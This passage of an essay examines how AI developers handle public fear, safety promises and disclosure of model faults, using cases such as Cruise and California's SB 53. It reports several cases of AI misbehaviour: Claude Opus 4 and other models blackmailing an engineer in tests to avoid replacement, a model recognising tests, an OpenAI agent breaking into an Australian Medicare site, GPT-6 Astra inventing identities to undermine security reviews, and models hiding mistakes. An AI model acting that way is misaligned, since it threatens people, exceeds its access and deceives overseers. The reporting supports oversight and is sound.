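AI companies have also tried to make the public like them more. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business. OpenAI promised the show editorial independence but placed it under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. In late 2025 Meta spent about $6.4 million on television advertisements about the jobs a data center brought to a small Iowa town. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised during the Super Bowl in February. OpenAI's commercial encouraged people to build things with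 its coding tool, and Anthropic's made fun of chatbots that show advertisements.

Other efforts addressed the fear that AI will take people's jobs and make a few people very rich. In April OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a share in AI's profits. It also suggested trials of a four-day week at full pay. In January Amodei had written that Anthropic's founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

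Only OpenAI's policy paper dealt with the safety of models. It proposed audits and ways to contain dangerous models, but most of these proposals needed government action. None of these efforts required a developer to test a model for longer or delay a release. Some were still more than public relations. A wealth fund would do more than any safety test for someone who loses a job to AI, and giving away 80% of a fortune is a real sacrifice. But OpenAI gives up nothing for the fund unless Congress creates it, and Anthropic's founders can keep their pledge without making Claude any safer.

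Companies may see public fear mainly as a communication problem. Paul Argenti, a corporate reputation expert at Dartmouth College, told Axios that the first company to understand the power of communication "is going to win." He thought Google and Microsoft had savvier strategies than the frontier labs and recalled an early Google advertisement about a father writing to his daughter. An advertisement that calmed customers would cost a company much less than holding back a model.

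### "Fear-based marketing"

Some executives instead talk about how dangerous AI is. In the spring of 2026, Amodei repeated a warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis," just after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Altman called this "fear-based marketing." The charge is less convincing because Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and by September 2026 he was also calling for a slowdown.

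Other critics think the warnings are a distraction. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of apocalypse or redemption makes people overlook data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Yet local opposition to data centers shows that Americans haven't overlooked them. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) says that the industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The industry has spread that story, but many academic researchers also take the risk seriously, judging by their 2023 estimates of the chance of extinction.

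The executives may also mean what they say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that people inside the companies work with models the public hasn't seen, so the danger seems obvious to them, but they find it hard to describe without sounding suspicious. Many Americans see little in their own experience to support the claim that today's AI will transform people's lives. If executives say that future AI will be far more powerful, people ask why the companies are racing to build it.

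Warnings are also risky marketing. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that they could encourage voters to demand regulation. That would be less of a problem for Anthropic, which supports some regulation. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Olson, said that Amodei was surely sincere about his proposals in September but that they "would be good for his business over the long-term." Both can be true, so an executive's sincerity wouldn't show whether the company is careful.

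Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, argues that companies make people more anxious by admitting the danger of AI, though they might hope to reassure them. The essay responds to Amodei's warning that AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems." Gardels thinks the question is now whether anyone can build safeguards good enough to keep AI under human control. A frightened reader might well conclude that the companies should stop altogether.

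The polls don't show that the executives' warnings in September either alarmed or calmed people. Nearly the same share of Americans said AI was moving too fast in the Associated Press poll that followed the warnings as in Pew's February poll. The questions differed, so a small change could have gone unnoticed, but probably not a large one. Most people may already have made up their minds. Actions might reassure them more than words, since most daily users in Just Capital's survey said a slowdown would increase their trust.

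### Promises that others can enforce

Some people welcome even insincere promises, because a court, regulator or journalist can hold a company to what it has promised in public. For example, Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, and that it would delete their pictures if they closed their accounts. In 2019 NBC News revealed that the company was using customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses.

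The Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum of breaking both promises. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the photos it had wrongly kept and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It paid no fine, but losing a model can hurt an AI company more than a fine. The commission did not have to prove that Everalbum had been insincere. The company had made specific promises to its customers, a reporter found out how it was using their photos, and the commission already had the power to punish deception.

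Most promises about frontier AI are much harder to enforce. California's 2025 law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity from a court case could hurt a developer far more than the fine, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The developer also writes the framework, so it can choose wording that is hard to violate.

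A promise that nobody can enforce may be worse than no promise. In the pollution example by Maxwell and colleagues, companies have to make real improvements to persuade the public not to campaign for a law. If the public accepts a promise instead, the companies avoid the law without improving anything. King and Lenox similarly worried that Responsible Care could act as a "smoke screen" for companies that polluted more than their neighbors.

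## Whether scrutiny makes developers say less

Outsiders can hold a developer to its promises only if they know how its models behave, and they learn most of that from the developer. Public fear could therefore backfire by discouraging disclosure if people blame a company that reports a fault but not a rival that keeps quiet about the same one.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer finds a fault in its model and has to decide whether to report it. The figures below are hypothetical.

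| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost if outsiders expose a cover-up | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm public | 50 | 200 | 10% | 20 | Silence, by 30 |
| Frightened public | 100 | 400 | 10% | 40 | Silence, by 60 |
| Frightened public, evaluators inside the company | 100 | 400 | 40% | 160 | Reporting, by 60 |
| Frightened public, large fine for concealment | 100 | 1,400 | 10% | 140 | Reporting, by 40 |
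| Frightened public, all developers must report | 30 | 400 | 10% | 40 | Reporting, by 10 |

In the second row, fear doubles the harm to the developer whether it reports the fault or keeps quiet, so the advantage of keeping quiet also doubles. Fear encourages honesty only if it also makes exposure more likely, perhaps because more journalists are looking, or if it makes people much angrier about a cover-up than about the fault. In the last row, reporting does the developer less harm because no single company looks unusually dangerous.

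Developers can justify withholding some information. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, a race is often more dangerous when competitors know how capable their rivals are. But that is a reason to withhold information about a model's strengths, not about most of its faults.

### The blackmail headlines

The best-known case of a developer being blamed over its own report is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Willison noted that the system card was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the previous one. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal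 the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic explained how artificial the test was. According to BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Anthropic wrote in the system card that such extreme behavior was "rare and difficult to elicit," though more common than in earlier models. The test gave the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. In one version of the two-choice test, it chose blackmail 84% of the time, but the behavior can still be rare overall because few real situations resemble the test.

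Headlines varied in whether they kept this context. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) made the setting clear, while Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) left it out. Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025) was the most misleading, since it told readers that the model would likely blackmail them if they tried to shut it down. Anthropic had not seen the model blackmail any real user.

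Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic researcher, protested that "it's not just Claude" and that all frontier models did this. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing reports on their own models. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz quotes David Manheim, who compared Anthropic to a car company that was the only one to count the people its cars killed. Such a company would look monstrously unsafe but would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the deaths.

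Anthropic responded by publishing more. In June it released a larger study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, describes the study as emphasizing that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96% of runs of one test, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. This time the coverage, including an article in Fortune (2025), named the rivals too. The study was partly self-defense, but testing a rival's models also makes it harder for that rival to benefit from staying silent.

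In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests they had run on each other's models. The next month, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognized when it was being tested, which cast doubt on some of its good results. So the headlines don't seem to have made Anthropic more secretive. But Anthropic has built its reputation on taking these dangers seriously, so it may benefit from reports that would only hurt another company. Outsiders also can't count the tests that other developers decided not to run after seeing the headlines.

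### Late and missing system cards

Developers were already publishing system cards late, or not at all, before the blackmail story.

| Model | Release in 2025 | System card | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | March 25 | About three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | April 14 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 9 | About six weeks later | No detailed public explanation |

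The coverage in May can't have caused the first two, which came before it. Grok 4 came afterwards, but xAI had never published much about its safety tests, so there is little reason to think it was reacting to Anthropic's experience. A simpler explanation for all three is that the developers were rushing to release their models and left the paperwork for later.

The delay had only minor consequences for Google. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, and Google said it was keeping them. The letter got far less attention than the blackmail test, even though unreported results can be much worse than published ones.

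### Openness by year

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the longest record of what developers disclose. It scores companies on 100 kinds of information, from the data they train on to how people use the finished model. The table shows the six companies that all three editions covered.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
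|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Changes in method exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which let them earn points by disclosing things they had never published. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The mix of companies also changed, and two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with scores of 14.

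Still, some of the decline was real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing how much computing and energy it used for training. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among the companies that didn't submit one in 2025, though it still scored higher than OpenAI, Google and Meta.

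Public fear is a poor explanation for these changes. Americans' concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while the average score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17. The companies were most secretive about their training data and computing. They usually published some results from tests of their models' risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. A company that mainly feared criticism would presumably have hidden those results first.

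Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, which fits the idea that public attention discourages openness. But the reason may be that business customers ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues also found that five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

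### Research that companies held back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former employees, "strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. It had also reportedly blocked one about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it worried OpenAI would see the paper as an attack.

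Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research about AI's harmful effects, such as job losses. At least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world.

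Both reports relied heavily on anonymous employees, so neither shows how often this happens. They do help distinguish two motives for secrecy, competition and fear of criticism. If information would help a rival but embarrass nobody, the developer is probably keeping it secret because of competition. Fear of criticism is the more likely reason when the information would embarrass the developer but be useless to a rival.

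| What the developer withheld or delayed | Useful to a rival? | Embarrassing? | Likelier motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's new methods | Yes | Hardly | Protecting a lead |
| Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini's weaknesses | A little | Yes | Fear of criticism |
| OpenAI's research on job losses | Hardly | Yes | Fear of criticism |
| Sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Unclear; copyright lawsuits are another reason |
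| System cards | A little | Sometimes | Unclear; haste is another reason |

OpenAI's economic research is the clearest sign that public fear can lead to secrecy, because it concerns job losses to AI, one of the public's most common fears. Not every developer responds with secrecy, since Anthropic has published a good deal on the same subject, including the fall in entry-level hiring among its own technical staff.

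Silence about training data is harder to classify. A list of sources would help competitors copy a model, but it would also help authors sue and might anger people who found their own work on it. Any of these reasons would be enough for a developer to withhold the list, and outsiders can't tell which one led it to do so.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows how expensive an incomplete account can be. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

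Cruise told reporters about the first driver but not about the dragging. It played the full video to regulators, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings, and employees who knew about the dragging didn't mention it. A law firm hired to investigate found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting the impression that their car had caused the accident. It did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators. Fear of bad press seems to have contributed directly to Cruise's silence about the dragging.

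California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. The chief executive resigned in November, and in December Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty for filing incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

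The silence was only one cause of this. The dragging was a serious fault, and General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. But the fines were tiny compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise needed regulators to trust it before it could carry passengers without a driver in California. A company that sells a chatbot usually doesn't need such a permit, so it risks much less by keeping quiet.

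### OpenAI's late email to Australia

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. According to the government, the agent took some unpublished data but no personal information. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the break-in.

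OpenAI may not have known about the breach for most of that delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI may therefore not have noticed the breach for about 55 days, but it knew for at least 29 days before it said anything. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message until the next day.

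Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give a detailed account. This is plausible, since OpenAI was publicly admitting to other problems in August. But it could have sent a short warning before the investigation was finished. Altman also met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September and, according to Marles, didn't mention the breach.

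On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI announced a new policy on reporting misbehavior by its models and published six examples. They did not include the Australian breach, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made public on September 24. In Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Albanese says that OpenAI took "way too long" and that an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges.

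The government was slow too. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office didn't hear about the email for nine days, and that officials then worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company sent Kwon to answer lawmakers' questions on October 6 and conceded that it had handled the incident badly. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider making such reports compulsory.

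In November, Albanese accepted all the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that every frontier company operating in Australia would have to notify the government quickly of incidents or face financial penalties, which the government hasn't yet specified. Legislation is due in 2027.

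So far OpenAI has mainly suffered embarrassment, and its rivals will also have to follow the new rules. The breach alone might have led to the same regulator, since Marles called it the first of its kind against the Australian government. But the delay is probably why the planned requirements include rapid notification.

### Laws that require reports

In the hypothetical example, a legal duty to report can give the developer a stronger incentive to disclose problems. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, has imposed such a duty since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so releasing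 such a model without a system card can now break the law.

The definition of an incident is narrow, covering only deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The Australian breach probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody was hurt. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

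The European Union's rules are broader. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Wan and colleagues found that the code's signatories scored slightly higher on openness than other companies, but the scores predate the Commission's power to issue fines, and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

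Californian and European officials don't have to publish the reports they receive. Confidentiality makes honesty less risky for developers, because they avoid the headlines that Anthropic got. American aviation has used this approach since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an honest mistake by reporting it, and the system has received more than two million reports. The drawback for AI is that customers and voters can't respond to faults they don't know about.

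### Employees and outside evaluators

A duty to report works only if somebody might notice when a company breaks it. Employees worried enough to risk their careers are one safeguard. The public learned about the restrictions on research at Google DeepMind and OpenAI only because staff talked to reporters. California's law protects whistleblowers whose work involves managing catastrophic risks, but not every employee who might see a problem. The European Union opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of its AI law in November 2025, and began protecting people who report breaches from retaliation in August 2026.

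Outside evaluators can find faults without waiting for an employee to come forward. In September 2026, KQED reported that Transluce, an AI evaluation organization, had found agents apparently from OpenAI trying to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson describes how the model invented identities in simulations and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. Because the institute ran the tests, OpenAI could not have prevented these findings by choosing not to test the model itself.

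Evaluators who work inside a company could see more, including faults in models the company never releases. But they help much less if the company chooses what they examine or if they need its approval to publish.

### Whether reporting has risen

Developers have told the public about more incidents since the Californian and European duties began, but probably not mainly because of those duties. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI researcher Kai Chen describes the company's September disclosures as voluntary and says the industry has no common standard. The six examples included models that hid their mistakes and a model that searched for leaked passwords to other services, and most wouldn't obviously count as incidents under California's law.

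OpenAI promised in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* to keep publishing such reports. According to Fried and Sabin, the company aims to report simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organizations can take longer, and the Australian breach would probably have been one of those.

Disclosures may also have risen because there were more incidents to disclose, as agents became much more capable in 2026, and because OpenAI began searching its old records after the Hugging Face breach. The confidential reports can't settle the question yet, because California won't publish its first anonymized summary of them until 2027 and there is no count from before the law to compare it with.
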